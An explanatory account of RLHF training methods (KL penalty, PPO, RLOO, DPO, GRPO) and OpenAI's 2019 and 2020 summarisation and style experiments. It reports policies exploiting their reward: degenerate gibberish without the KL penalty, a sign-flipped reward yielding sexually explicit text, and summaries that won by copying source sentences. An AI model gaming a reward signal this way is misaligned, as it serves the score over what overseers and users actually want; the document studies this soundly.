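$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \rho), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi,\rho) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}\right]$$

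where $r$ is the reward model's score and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Both terms are averages over texts that the policy writes, so they can be combined into one reward for each text:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

If a text is twice as likely under the policy as under the starting model, the deduction is $\beta \log 2$, or about $0.69\beta$. If the text is less likely under the policy, the deduction is negative and so increases the reward. The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the logarithm is a sum, and the program can apply the deduction token by token. Only the reward model's score has to come at the end of the text.

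Ziegler and colleagues give three reasons for the penalty. It rewards variety, which discourages the policy from writing the same high-scoring text every time. It keeps the policy near the kind of text the reward model was trained on. And it was part of the task itself in their style tasks, where labellers judged how positive or descriptive a passage was and the penalty kept the text coherent and on topic.

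The researchers also trained a policy without the penalty that pulled it towards ordinary English, using a sentiment classifier in place of the labellers. When given a passage from a novel to continue, the policy produced strings such as "easily easily easily!". It still produced gibberish when they replaced the penalty with a bonus for variety, so the pull towards ordinary English was essential. The penalty protects only fluency. In another run, a bug reversed the reward and the policy produced fluent, sexually explicit text.

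The penalty came from work on music. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) started with a network that predicted the next note of a melody but wrote tunes that wandered and repeated themselves. They wanted to train it on rules of music theory, but the rules were an incomplete account of good music, so they also wanted it to retain what it had learned from real melodies. Their objective was the reward divided by a constant $c$, minus the KL divergence from the original network. Multiplying this by $c$ gives the objective above, with $c$ as $\beta$. In a study, people found the resulting melodies significantly more pleasing than those of the original network.

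Three years later, *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2019) applied the penalty to chatbots. The rewards came from signs that people were enjoying a conversation, such as positive words and longer chats. The chatbots learned from a fixed set of recorded conversations, without trying new replies during training. A program trained this way tends to overestimate the value of replies that the recordings don't cover. The penalty kept the chatbots close to a pretrained language model, and so to replies for which they had evidence. A reward model trained on a limited set of summaries creates much the same problem of overestimation.

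### Choosing how far the policy may drift

It is hard to tell from $\beta$ alone how far a policy will move. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, report three runs with the same starting model and reward model. Halving $\beta$ from 0.10 to 0.05 increased the policy's drift fivefold, from 3.8 to 19.0 nats, and a $\beta$ of 0.07 gave a drift of 9.4 nats. (A nat is the unit of KL divergence when using natural logarithms.)

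Ziegler and colleagues found that even runs with the same $\beta$ could end at quite different distances because of randomness in training, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments they therefore fixed the distance and let a controller adjust $\beta$:

$$e_t = \text{clip}\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_t,\rho) - \mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}},\, -0.2,\, 0.2\right), \qquad \beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1 + 0.1\,e_t)$$

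Suppose the target is 10 nats and the policy has reached 15. The relative error is 0.5, which the clip reduces to 0.2, so $\beta$ rises by 2%. If the policy stays this far above the target, $\beta$ doubles after about 35 adjustments. The targets were 10 nats for positive text and 6 for descriptive text. For summaries, the researchers kept $\beta$ fixed at 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts.

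In the main 2020 run with the smaller model, which had 1.3 billion parameters, the policy ended 18.0 nats from its starting model. With $\beta$ set to 0.05, the average deduction was 18 × 0.05 = 0.9, so the total reward rose only if the reward model scored the new summaries more than 0.9 higher on average. By the logistic formula, a lead of 0.9 means that a labeller should prefer the new summary 71% of the time. The larger model, with 6.7 billion parameters, drifted 14.0 nats at the same $\beta$, for a deduction of 0.7.

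Eighteen nats means that a typical summary from the trained policy is about 66 million times as likely under that policy as under the starting model. That is a factor of only about 1.45 per token over 48 tokens, the maximum length the researchers aimed for.

### The policy at the end of the road

The penalised objective has an exact solution. Define a policy that reweights the starting model's texts by their reward:

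$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\rho(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective for one prompt gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}\right] = \beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi^*)$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two policies are the same, so $\pi^*$ is the best possible policy.

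If the starting model is equally likely to write two texts whose scores differ by 1, the optimal policy favours the higher-scoring text by odds of $e^{1/\beta}$ to 1. With $\beta = 1$, the odds are about 2.7 to 1. The logistic formula gives the same odds that a labeller would choose that text, so the policy would write each text about as often as labellers prefer it. With $\beta = 0.05$, the odds are $e^{20}$, or about 485 million to 1. The policy would then practically never write the lower-scoring text, although the reward model still predicts that labellers would prefer it 27% of the time.

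Small differences in reward matter too. At a gap of 0.1, the reward model predicts that labellers will split about 52 to 48. Such a gap could easily be an error in the model, yet at this $\beta$ the optimal policy favours the higher-scoring text by 7 to 1. With a penalty of 0.05, the policy can drift up to 20 nats for each extra point of reward, so the penalty restrains it only weakly. The 2020 runs stopped after a fixed number of summaries and steadily lowered the learning rate, which presumably restrained the policy too. If so, training for longer with the same $\beta$ may produce a more extreme policy.

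Ziegler and colleagues used a small model and the sentiment classifier to check how close training came to the optimum. They estimated the optimal policy's reward by drawing many continuations from the starting model and reweighting them with the formula. After two million training episodes, the length of their main runs, the PPO policies earned clearly less reward than the best possible for the same drift. Further training closed most of the gap. The check worked only at small drifts, because at larger ones the starting model hardly ever writes the texts that the optimal policy is most likely to write.

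### The 2020 settings and the value network

Stiennon and colleagues used these settings for their two main runs:

| Setting | Choice |
|---|---|
| Policy starts from | Supervised baseline |
| Value network starts from | Reward model |
| Discount $\gamma$ | 1 |
| $\lambda$ | 0.95 |
| KL penalty $\beta$ | 0.05 |
| Passes over each batch | 4 |
| Summaries per batch | 512 (smaller model), 256 (larger model) |
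| Total summaries written in training | 1 million |

In 2019, one network with two outputs served as both the policy and the value function. The 2020 team used two separate networks because they found that early updates to the value estimate could damage what the policy had learned in pretraining. A separate value network can also start as a copy of the reward model, which is already trained to score finished summaries, so the copy only has to learn to score unfinished ones.

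The evidence for using separate networks is a single comparison of training curves, in which they clearly achieved higher scores from the reward model. The comparison did not measure people's opinions of the summaries. It may also have tested two changes at once, if the separate network had the benefit of starting from the reward model.

Ziegler and colleagues had tried sharing a network between the policy and the reward model, hoping that a reward model that learned alongside the policy would be harder to exploit. They couldn't get it to work because they had at most 60,000 labelled examples for the reward model but two million episodes for the policy, and a shared network could not do well on both tasks without memorising the labels.

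Separate networks take up more memory. The policy, its frozen starting model, the reward model and the value network were all the same size, so training the larger policy, which had 6.7 billion parameters, involved about 27 billion parameters in total. That run took the equivalent of one graphics processor working for about 320 days.

### Does the task need PPO?

When the 2020 results came out, some readers questioned whether the task needed reinforcement learning. If a summary names the wrong city, a labeller could mark that word, and ordinary training could make it less likely. A verdict on the whole summary doesn't record which word was wrong, so the reward model and the policy have to be trained to recover that information. Marking words makes sense for local mistakes, but it doesn't help when a summary leaves out something important, because no word is wrong. The 2020 policies improved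 most in their coverage of important information.

A more modest proposal is to keep reinforcement learning and use a simpler algorithm. REINFORCE, which dates from 1992, treats the whole text as one action. As *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) explains, it samples a text and changes the parameters in proportion to

$$R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where the gradient is the direction that makes the text more likely. High-scoring texts get a bigger push. The drawback is noise, which had given the algorithm a poor reputation for tasks with many possible actions.

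Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, argue that this reputation comes from training networks that start out random or weak. A pretrained language model concentrates its probability on a few sensible tokens, so its updates are much less erratic. They tested this by changing parts of PPO on models of about seven billion parameters. The clip took effect less than 5% of the time, and removing it slightly improved the results, in sharp contrast to its effect on the simulated robots. They also tried four values of $\lambda$. Reward was highest at 1, where the value network matters least, and fell steadily as $\lambda$ decreased.

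That result casts some doubt on the 2020 setting of 0.95. In a 48-token summary, the surprise at the last token counts toward the first with a weight of $0.95^{47}$, or 9%. The training signal for the early tokens therefore depends mostly on the value network's predictions about an unfinished summary.

A method called REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) removes the value network altogether. The policy writes $k$ texts for each prompt, and the advantage of each one is its reward minus the average reward of the others:

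$$\hat A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j$$

Suppose four summaries of a post receive rewards of 1.0, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The average reward of the other three is 0.33 for the first summary, so its advantage is 0.67. The second summary's advantage is 0.13, and the last two have advantages of −0.4 each. Subtracting the average also removes the arbitrary offset that a reward model can have for each post, since all four rewards contain the same offset. However, generating several texts per prompt takes extra time.

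The table shows how often GPT-4, an OpenAI model, judged each method's output better than a human-written summary of a Reddit post or the preferred reply in a set of chatbot conversations. Direct preference optimisation, in the last row, uses no reinforcement learning.

| Method | Reddit summaries | Chatbot replies (Llama model) |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four texts per prompt | 77.9% | 64.1% |
| RLOO, two texts per prompt | 74.2% | 62.2% |
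| REINFORCE, minus a running average of rewards | 70.7% | 55.3% |
| Policy gradient with a learned baseline, token by token | 70.4% | 52.3% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 32.0% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 66.6% | 61.9% |

The third and fourth rows are the most direct evidence about the value network. On Reddit summaries, a running average did as well as a trained value network.

PPO's result on chatbot replies is suspiciously poor. Its replies averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with about 60 for RLOO, so PPO may have been badly tuned. If so, the experiment still supports the complaint that PPO is hard to tune, but it doesn't show that a well-tuned version would do worse than RLOO. Ahmadian and colleagues also did not check their results with human judges or study what happens when a policy trains on a reward model for too long.

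RLOO needs three networks, one fewer than PPO. Both methods use the policy, the starting model and the reward model, but PPO also needs a value network. *Aligning to What?* (2025) incorrectly gives the difference as two networks.

### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to do without both the reward model and reinforcement learning. Their method, DPO, starts from the formula for the optimal policy and solves it for the reward:

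$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Any policy is therefore optimal for some reward, and its own probabilities show which one, apart from the term with $Z(x)$. That term would be very expensive to compute, because it is a sum over all possible texts. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in a comparison, as a reward model's offset for each post does. Putting the rest into the logistic formula gives a loss for the policy itself:

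$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\rho(y_w \mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\rho(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $y_w$ is the text the labeller chose, $y_l$ is the one they rejected, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Training raises the probability of $y_w$ relative to $y_l$ and gives more weight to pairs that the policy ranks wrongly.

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, and the policy has doubled the probability of the chosen text and halved that of the rejected one. The expression in brackets is then 0.1 × (0.69 + 0.69) = 0.14, which gives the labeller's choice a probability of only 0.535. To raise that to 0.731, the policy would have to change the odds between the texts by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. This calculation uses the formula for the optimal policy, rearranged to get rewards from the policy's probabilities.

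In a test where a sentiment classifier for film reviews supplied the true reward, DPO earned more reward than PPO at every level of drift from the starting model, even when PPO trained on the true reward. Both methods have the same optimum, so PPO must have failed to reach it, as Ziegler and colleagues had seen in 2019.

Rafailov and colleagues trained a six-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts, using the comparisons that OpenAI had collected in 2020. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO. On news articles, which neither policy had trained on, the figures were 36% for DPO and 26% for PPO. DPO was also less sensitive to temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses tokens.

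The direct comparison on Reddit posts is closer than this suggests. People preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 58% of 272 responses, with a margin of error of about six points. GPT-4 preferred DPO's 54% of the time when it was told to look for a concise summary and 47% when it wasn't, so the winner depended on the wording of the instructions. Ahmadian's group found PPO one point ahead on the same task. The two methods therefore seem about equally good at summaries, and the strongest argument for DPO is that it's much simpler to run.

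In its basic form, however, DPO learns only from pairs that somebody has already labelled. PPO also used unlabelled Reddit posts, because a reward model can score a summary of any post. In this form of DPO, the policy also writes nothing new during training, so people cannot see and correct the mistakes it has just learned to make. Such corrections were important for the robots and Atari agents.

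$\beta$ also still has to be chosen. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) adjusts it during training, as the 2019 controller did. For each pair, the method tests whether a slightly higher or lower $\beta$ would be better, and the average $\beta$ over a batch becomes the starting point for the next batch.

### Methods in use in 2025 and 2026

By 2025, many developers had dropped the value network. The Chinese company DeepSeek used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) to train R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025. GRPO keeps PPO's clip but, like RLOO, compares several answers to the same prompt. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. For the four summaries above, the advantages are 1.5, 0.3, −0.9 and −0.9.

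*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes GRPO as successful in reasoning tasks and says it needs no learned reward model. That is true when a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics. GRPO still needs a way to score summaries or advice, and DeepSeek used reward models trained on preferences for such tasks when training R1.

Developers also combine the methods. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that publishes its training recipes, used DPO on pairs of answers and then reinforcement learning with a variant of GRPO for its OLMo 3 models in November 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish much less about the algorithms behind their current models.

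## The 2019 experiments on style and summaries

Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to four writing tasks, two about style and two about summaries. Five thousand comparisons were enough to change the style of GPT-2's writing. Policies trained on 60,000 comparisons wrote summaries that labellers preferred to human-written ones, but mostly by copying sentences from the source.

### Picking the best of four

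The policy and the reward model both started from the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Labellers working for Scale AI, a data-labelling company, read a prompt and four possible texts and picked the best one. A prompt could be a 500-token news article, so offering four texts instead of two made better use of the time spent reading it. A choice among four also carries up to two bits of information, compared with one for a choice between two.

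The researchers had first asked for ratings from 1 to 10 but, as often happens with scores, labellers used the scale differently from one another and shifted their standards as the policy changed. Ratings also made careless work harder to catch, because if most scores were 7s and 8s, a labeller could pass the quality checks with a simple strategy.

Scale AI taught each task to a few trusted labellers, using written instructions and examples that the researchers had labelled. The company then mixed test questions into its freelancers' work and dropped people who did badly on them. The test questions were ones on which several of the trusted labellers had agreed.

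### A classifier in place of people

One experiment used no human labels. The researchers trained a classifier on Amazon reviews to tell positive text from negative, and treated its log odds that a text was positive as the true reward. A simulated labeller always picked the continuation with the highest true reward. Using a reward learned from 20,000 to 60,000 of these choices, a small GPT-2 with 124 million parameters reached nearly as high a true reward as it did when trained on the true reward directly. Early in training, the learned reward sometimes led to faster progress than the true reward, as it had for some of the simulated robots in 2017.

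### Happier and more vivid prose

For the style tasks, the policy was given 32 to 64 tokens from a book and generated 24 more. In one task, labellers picked the most positive and happy continuation. In the other, they picked the most vividly descriptive one, counting only physical details. The table shows how often labellers preferred a policy trained on 5,000 comparisons, all collected before reinforcement learning began. Each figure covers 1,024 passages, with a majority vote of three labellers on each.

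| Opponent | Positive text | Descriptive text |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 88% | 86% |
| Policy trained on the review classifier | 77% | not tested |
| Policy trained on 20,000 comparisons | 48% | 47% |
| Policy trained on 5,000 comparisons, collected online | 50% | 48% |

Neither four times as many labels nor online feedback made a noticeable difference. The robots and Atari agents, by contrast, went wrong when all the comparisons came at the start. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that style tasks need very little data, since earlier work had shown that pretrained language models can learn to recognise sentiment from a handful of examples. The KL penalty may also have helped by limiting how far the policies drifted.

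The simulated labeller's 20,000 to 60,000 answers are consistent with this because the two tests had different standards. The classifier test measured how close the policy came to the highest reward it could get by direct training, while the human test measured only whether people liked the result better than before.

The positive policy expressed happiness in a fairly narrow range of ways. Ziegler and colleagues print nine of its continuations, chosen at random, and seven mention a smile. In one prompt, three people walk up to the counter of a police station, and the constable greets them with a smile in all three continuations. The policy trained on the review classifier produced odder text. In a scene where Vikings push a woman to the floor, it wrote "I love this whole room." That sounds like the product reviews the classifier was trained on, and this may explain why people preferred the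 policy trained on human choices.

Huang, Liu and Von Werra (2024), in *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, independently rewrote OpenAI's code in current software and got nearly identical learning curves on both style tasks. According to their post for the ICLR conference, part of OpenAI's original data had been lost or corrupted, so they used similar datasets. Their results confirm that the training procedure works as described, but they did not repeat the human evaluations or the summarisation runs. OpenAI's released code supports only the 124-million-parameter model.

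### The flipped sign

During the work on positive text, a change to the code introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. Normally this would have been easy to spot, because the KL penalty is part of the policy's reward and reverses with it:

$$\text{intended: } r - \beta\log\frac{\pi}{\rho} \qquad\quad \text{everything reversed: } -r + \beta\log\frac{\pi}{\rho}$$

In the second version, the policy earns more by moving away from ordinary English, so it soon writes gibberish. But this bug also flipped the sign of the penalty itself, and the two reversals cancelled out:

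$$\text{with the bug: } -r - \beta\log\frac{\pi}{\rho}$$

Training therefore still pushed the policy to write natural English, but now also to write the text that labellers would like least. Labellers had instructions to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, however cheerful it was. The policy quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, even when the opening was innocent.

The researchers were asleep while this happened and found out only when training had finished. They suggest letting any labeller halt a run that has gone wrong, just as a worker in Toyota's factories can stop the production line by pulling the Andon cord.

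### Summaries that beat the human ones

The summarisation tasks used two datasets. One contained Reddit posts whose authors had added their own short summary, marked "TL;DR" for "too long; didn't read". The other contained articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, with the sites' highlights as reference summaries. The policy read up to 500 tokens of the source, followed by "TL;DR:", and wrote up to 75 tokens. Labellers were to choose summaries that stated the important points accurately and made sense on their own, and to penalise anything that did not appear in the source.

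Here the researchers collected most comparisons online. Out of a total of $N$ labels, they gathered $N_0$ before reinforcement learning began. By the time the policy had written $n$ of its two million training summaries, they wanted to have

$$l(n) = N_0 + (N - N_0)\left[1 - \left(1 - \frac{n}{2{,}000{,}000}\right)^2\right]$$

labels, and training paused if the labellers fell behind. Halfway through, three quarters of the later labels had to be in. The program retrained the reward model 19 times along the way, each time starting again from GPT-2 and using all the labels so far.

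The researchers did online runs with 15,000, 30,000 and 60,000 labels, and one run with 60,000 labels all collected in advance. They also fine-tuned a supervised baseline on the reference summaries, and trained another policy from that baseline with 60,000 human labels. As a very simple comparison, they used the first three sentences of the source. The table shows how often labellers preferred the main policy, which started from plain GPT-2 and was trained with 60,000 online labels.

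| Opponent | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 96% | 91% |
| Supervised baseline | 97% | 80% |
| Supervised baseline, then 60,000 labels | 80% | 74% |
| Reference summaries | 96% | 84% |
| First three sentences of the source | 45% | 40% |
| Same method, 30,000 labels | 40% | 62% |
| Same method, 15,000 labels | 79% | 47% |
| 60,000 labels, all collected in advance | 64% | 65% |

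Strangely, the policy beat human writers 96% of the time but lost to the first three sentences of the post. Opening sentences like these beat the reference summaries 97% of the time on Reddit and 89% on news.

Some of the figures are also noisy. On Reddit posts, the policy with 60,000 labels lost to the one with 30,000, and on news it narrowly lost to the one with 15,000. Extra labels should not make a policy worse, so the likely cause is chance differences between training runs. The researchers could not afford to repeat runs with human labellers, so the advantage of online feedback is also uncertain. The paper gives two different figures for that advantage on Reddit posts, 71% in the text and 64% in the table.

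Labellers preferred the main policy to both supervised baselines, but its score on ROUGE, which measures word overlap, was lower on news articles. It averaged 28.7, compared with 31.1 for the supervised baseline alone and 31.6 for both the supervised baseline with human labels and the first three sentences of each article.

### What the policies copied

The main policy mostly copied whole sentences. The table shows the copying rates. It also shows how many of 30 summaries of each kind made only claims supported by the source, according to the researchers who read them.

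| Summaries from | Copied sentences, Reddit | Copied sentences, news | Accurate, Reddit | Accurate, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 4% | 8% | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Supervised baseline | 3% | 16% | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Supervised baseline, then 60,000 labels | 6% | 30% | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| Main policy | 71% | 98% | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Human writers | 1% | 3% | not checked | not checked |

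Nothing in the design made the policy copy, though earlier summarisation systems often had a special mechanism for copying. The supervised models paraphrased badly, swapping names or merging sentences in ways that changed the meaning.

The copying was also somewhat selective, which is why Ziegler and colleagues call the policies "smart copiers". On Reddit, 28% of the main policy's summaries began with the first three words of the post, but only 0.2% did when the post opened with a word such as "hi" or "okay". On news articles, the share fell from 78% to 1.4% when the article began with a prefix such as "Winner:". But the untuned model hardly ever copied such openings either, so the policy may not have learned to avoid them from the human labels.

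One of the printed examples is a long post by a musician about the singer Emma Blackery. The policy skipped the opening remark about posting on YouTube and copied the next sentences almost word for word. The musician's own summary, which served as the reference, was "Emma music gud yes very love magic".

### Two explanations

Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations for the copying. The first is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. The instructions told labellers to penalise invented information, but not copying. GPT-2 sometimes copied before fine-tuning, and these summaries were accurate, so labellers chose them and training made copying more common. This fits the accuracy table well. A careful labeller should choose a copied sentence over a summary that gets the names wrong.

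The first explanation does not account for why labellers also rejected the human-written summaries. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), a post that accompanied the paper, reports that the researchers found those summaries accurate and better at conveying the overall message. Their second explanation is that labellers wanted to work quickly. It takes much less time to see that a sentence appears in the source than to check whether a paraphrase is true, so some labellers may have followed the rule "if the summary copies, then select it."

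Ziegler and colleagues often disagreed with their labellers. In the text of the paper, they report agreeing with them on 38% of the questions about positive text and 46% of those about Reddit summaries. The researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time, and guessing among the four options would give 25%. In an appendix table, however, 38% and 46% are the rates at which labellers agreed with one another, while a researcher and a labeller agreed 44% of the time on positive text and 38% on Reddit summaries.

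If the table is right, labellers agreed more with each other than with the researchers about summaries, but not about positive text. A shortcut that the labellers shared and the researchers did not use would produce this pattern. The evidence is weak, though, because the estimates involving researchers come from 100 questions per task and have a margin of error of five points.

Later evidence partly supports the labellers' judgment. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues trained their labellers much more closely, and these labellers also preferred the first three sentences of a news article to the reference summary. The researchers looked at 143 of the comparisons, found 20 in which the labeller strongly preferred the copied sentences, and thought the labellers' reasons made sense. Thirteen of the 20 reference summaries left out a key point, since news sites often write highlights for readers who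 have already seen the headline, and ten contained information not in the article. The copied sentences were also about 50% longer, which left room for more of the story, but labellers still slightly preferred them after a correction for length.

The 2019 labellers may therefore have had good reasons for their choice on news articles. The case that they relied on a shortcut is stronger for Reddit posts, where simple copying did poorly with the 2020 labellers. But the 2019 and 2020 Reddit results are not directly comparable, because Stiennon and colleagues kept only posts with a reference summary of 24 to 48 tokens, which would have excluded the seven-word summary about Emma's music. The 2019 policies had to write 55 to 75 tokens to avoid a fixed low score, so some of their wins over very short human summaries may have come from length alone.

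However the labellers made their choices, the reward model predicted them well enough that they preferred the policy's outputs. Scale AI's labellers judged policies trained on their colleagues' answers, so the final comparisons could not reveal a problem with the labelling. Ziegler and colleagues called this kind of evaluation "perilous" and printed samples so that readers could judge for themselves.

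### Labels within half an hour

The researchers blame the quality of the data, and they think online collection made it worse. A label had to come back about 30 minutes after the policy wrote the text, which left little time for checks. By the time Scale AI identified a careless labeller, the reward model might already have trained on some of that person's answers. The researchers often discovered a drop in quality only after a run ended.

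The test items came from the untuned model, so at first they looked just like the real questions. As the policy changed, its texts looked less and less like the test items, and a labeller could in principle have learned to recognise the test items and take care only on those.

Online collection also made the engineering harder. Labelling, reward learning and reinforcement learning all ran at once, so a bug in any of them broke the whole system. To find the bug, the researchers often had to switch back to offline training and run one part by itself.

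Offline training was simpler, but labellers judged its summaries worse, and those summaries often contained false statements. The team had expected online feedback to be crucial, so it used the same fast labelling process for the offline runs. The experiment therefore does not show how well offline training would have done with better labels.

Ziegler and colleagues concluded that the best compromise was to work in batches:

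1. Labellers compare a large set of texts from the current policy, with enough time for quality checks.
2. The reward model trains on all the labels collected so far.
3. The policy trains against the reward model, which stays fixed.
4. The new policy writes the texts for the next batch.

When labels are collected in batches, the reward model is still trained on the policy's newer outputs, but later. Human labels are expensive, so there are never very many of them, and retraining the reward model from scratch for each batch takes little compute. OpenAI used batches in the 2020 experiment.

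The researchers also thought that they were wrong to ask labellers which summary was better. One summary may be accurate but dull while another covers more but gets a detail wrong, and two honest people can disagree about which is better. The researchers proposed asking labellers to describe what is wrong with a summary, or to correct it. Two people might disagree about which fault is worst, but each would probably accept that the other had found a real one.

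### A reward learned from rated news summaries

In the same month, Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019) published a similar experiment with far less data, *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*. They used an existing collection of 2,500 summaries of 500 CNN and Daily Mail articles. Each article had four summaries by computer systems and one by a person, and five crowd workers had rated each summary. The researchers averaged the ratings, turned them into pairwise preferences between summaries of the same article, and fitted a reward model to these preferences with the logistic formula. Fitting the model directly to the ratings worked slightly less well.

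They first compared the learned reward with ROUGE. They called a summary good if its average rating was at least 0.5, on a scale from −1 to 1, and it was among the top two for its article. The last column of the table shows how many of the summaries each measure picked as good met this standard.

| Measure | Correlation with human ratings | Picks that were good |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.29 | 39% |
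| ROUGE-2 | 0.26 | 41% |
| Learned reward | 0.51 | 56% |

A system trained on ROUGE, which compares each summary with a reference summary, would be wrong more often than right about which summaries deserve a high reward. The learned reward does better without a reference summary, but it still makes many mistakes.

Böhm and colleagues then used the learned reward to train a program that builds a summary by selecting sentences from the article. The program copied by design, and the researchers gave it a small bonus for each of the article's first three sentences that it chose. Five people rated its summaries of 30 articles at 2.52 out of 3 on average, compared with 2.27 and 1.66 for two strong existing systems. The system with the lowest human rating had the highest ROUGE scores.

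A second program selected sentences and then rewrote them. The researchers trained one version on ROUGE and another on the learned reward. Three people compared the two versions on 20 articles and rated the learned-reward version higher for 75% of them and the ROUGE version higher for 15%. The samples are small, but these people were not the crowd workers whose ratings had trained the reward model, so the test avoids the circularity of the OpenAI evaluation.

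The rewritten summaries got lower ratings overall than the copied ones, partly because they contained errors. In one article, the boxer Floyd Mayweather arrived late for a workout, and his opponent Manny Pacquiao then promised to be on time. The summary attributed the promise to Mayweather. The learned reward could not correct such mistakes, because reinforcement learning trained only the part of the program that selected sentences, and the part that rewrote them had learned by imitation.

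## The 2020 experiment on Reddit summaries

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues returned to Reddit summaries with larger models and much more careful labelling. This time, labellers preferred the trained policy's summaries to those Reddit users had written for their own posts, and the policy achieved this without relying on copying text from the posts. The 1.3-billion-parameter policy also beat a model ten times its size that had only learned to imitate the users' summaries.

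### Choosing the posts

The researchers started from about three million posts that came with a "TL;DR". They removed nearly 20,000 duplicates and kept only forums that a general reader could follow. They also dropped updates to earlier posts, posts longer than 512 tokens, and posts on subjects such as suicide. That left 287,790 posts for reinforcement learning, which needs no reference summaries. For the supervised baselines, they kept only the 123,169 posts with a reference summary of 24 to 48 tokens. They held back about 5% of each set for testing.

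The length limits kept the human reference summaries and the machine summaries close enough in length to compare. They also made the references harder to beat, since very short ones were usually poor. A reward model later scored the discarded references more than 0.5 lower on average, which corresponds to odds of about 1.6 to 1 in favour of those that were kept.

Of the remaining posts, 54% came from one forum, r/relationships, and about two thirds dealt with relationships in some way. Stiennon and colleagues chose Reddit over news because copying the opening sentences summarizes news articles well but Reddit posts badly. In one post, a woman forgets to give her boss the schedule from her other job. The opening sentences describe the two jobs but don't mention the mistake, and a labeller rated them 3 out of 7.

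### Repairing the labels

OpenAI's 2019 labellers had to answer within about half an hour, and some may have used copying as a quick test of a summary's accuracy. For the 2020 experiment, OpenAI hired about 80 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and two labelling firms. According to its post about the experiment, it paid them by the hour rather than by the comparison, so they did not earn more by rushing.

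New labellers started with paid training on a shared set of comparisons. For some comparisons, they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept those who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough. After that, 10% to 20% of each person's questions came from a shared pool, so the researchers could see who disagreed with whom. They went over disagreements with the labellers, answered questions in a chat room, held video calls and dismissed the weakest performers.

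Labellers had to judge how well a summary would convey the post to someone who read only the summary. They therefore read each summary before the post and wrote down what they took it to mean, because an ambiguous phrase is easy to miss after reading the post. Then they read the post and compared the two summaries on a nine-point scale, from certain that one was better to certain that the other was.

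Labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time on pairs of summaries from the smaller supervised baseline, and researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. The margins of error are two and four points, so the difference could be due to chance. Guessing would give 50%. Agreement between researchers fell to about 65% on the hardest pairs, in which the same trained policy wrote both summaries. Agreement reached about 95% when researchers had discussed the comparisons.

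One disputed case shows why labellers do not agree more often. In the post, a woman whose mother left when she was 14 is anxious about shopping for a wedding dress with her future mother-in-law and is struggling to organise her bridesmaids. One summary covers both worries but wrongly says she doubts whether to try on dresses at all. The other is accurate but mentions only her fear of crying and offending her future mother-in-law. Four labellers chose the first summary and three chose the second.

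A majority vote of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. The researchers still collected only one label for most pairs, to cover more pairs. Removing the less confident labels made the reward model less accurate, and removing the labellers who agreed least with the researchers didn't help.

The labels came in batches, as Ziegler and colleagues had recommended. The first reward model learned from about 10,800 comparisons, the second from 41,900, the third from 47,100 and the last from about 65,000. The final additions included more than 8,000 pairs in which both summaries came from a policy trained on an earlier reward model, so that labellers could correct habits the policy had picked up. Most batches also compared the supervised baseline's summaries with the reference summaries to check whether the labellers' standards were drifting, and the result stayed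 about the same throughout.

### One post through the three steps

Stiennon and colleagues include a short post that makes their method easier to follow. Its author, a 20-year-old man, is going on his first date the next day. He had a girlfriend for three years but never went on actual dates. He met the new girl at a festival a few days ago, and they will cycle for half an hour to the beach, where it won't be warm enough to swim. He is nervous and wants tips.

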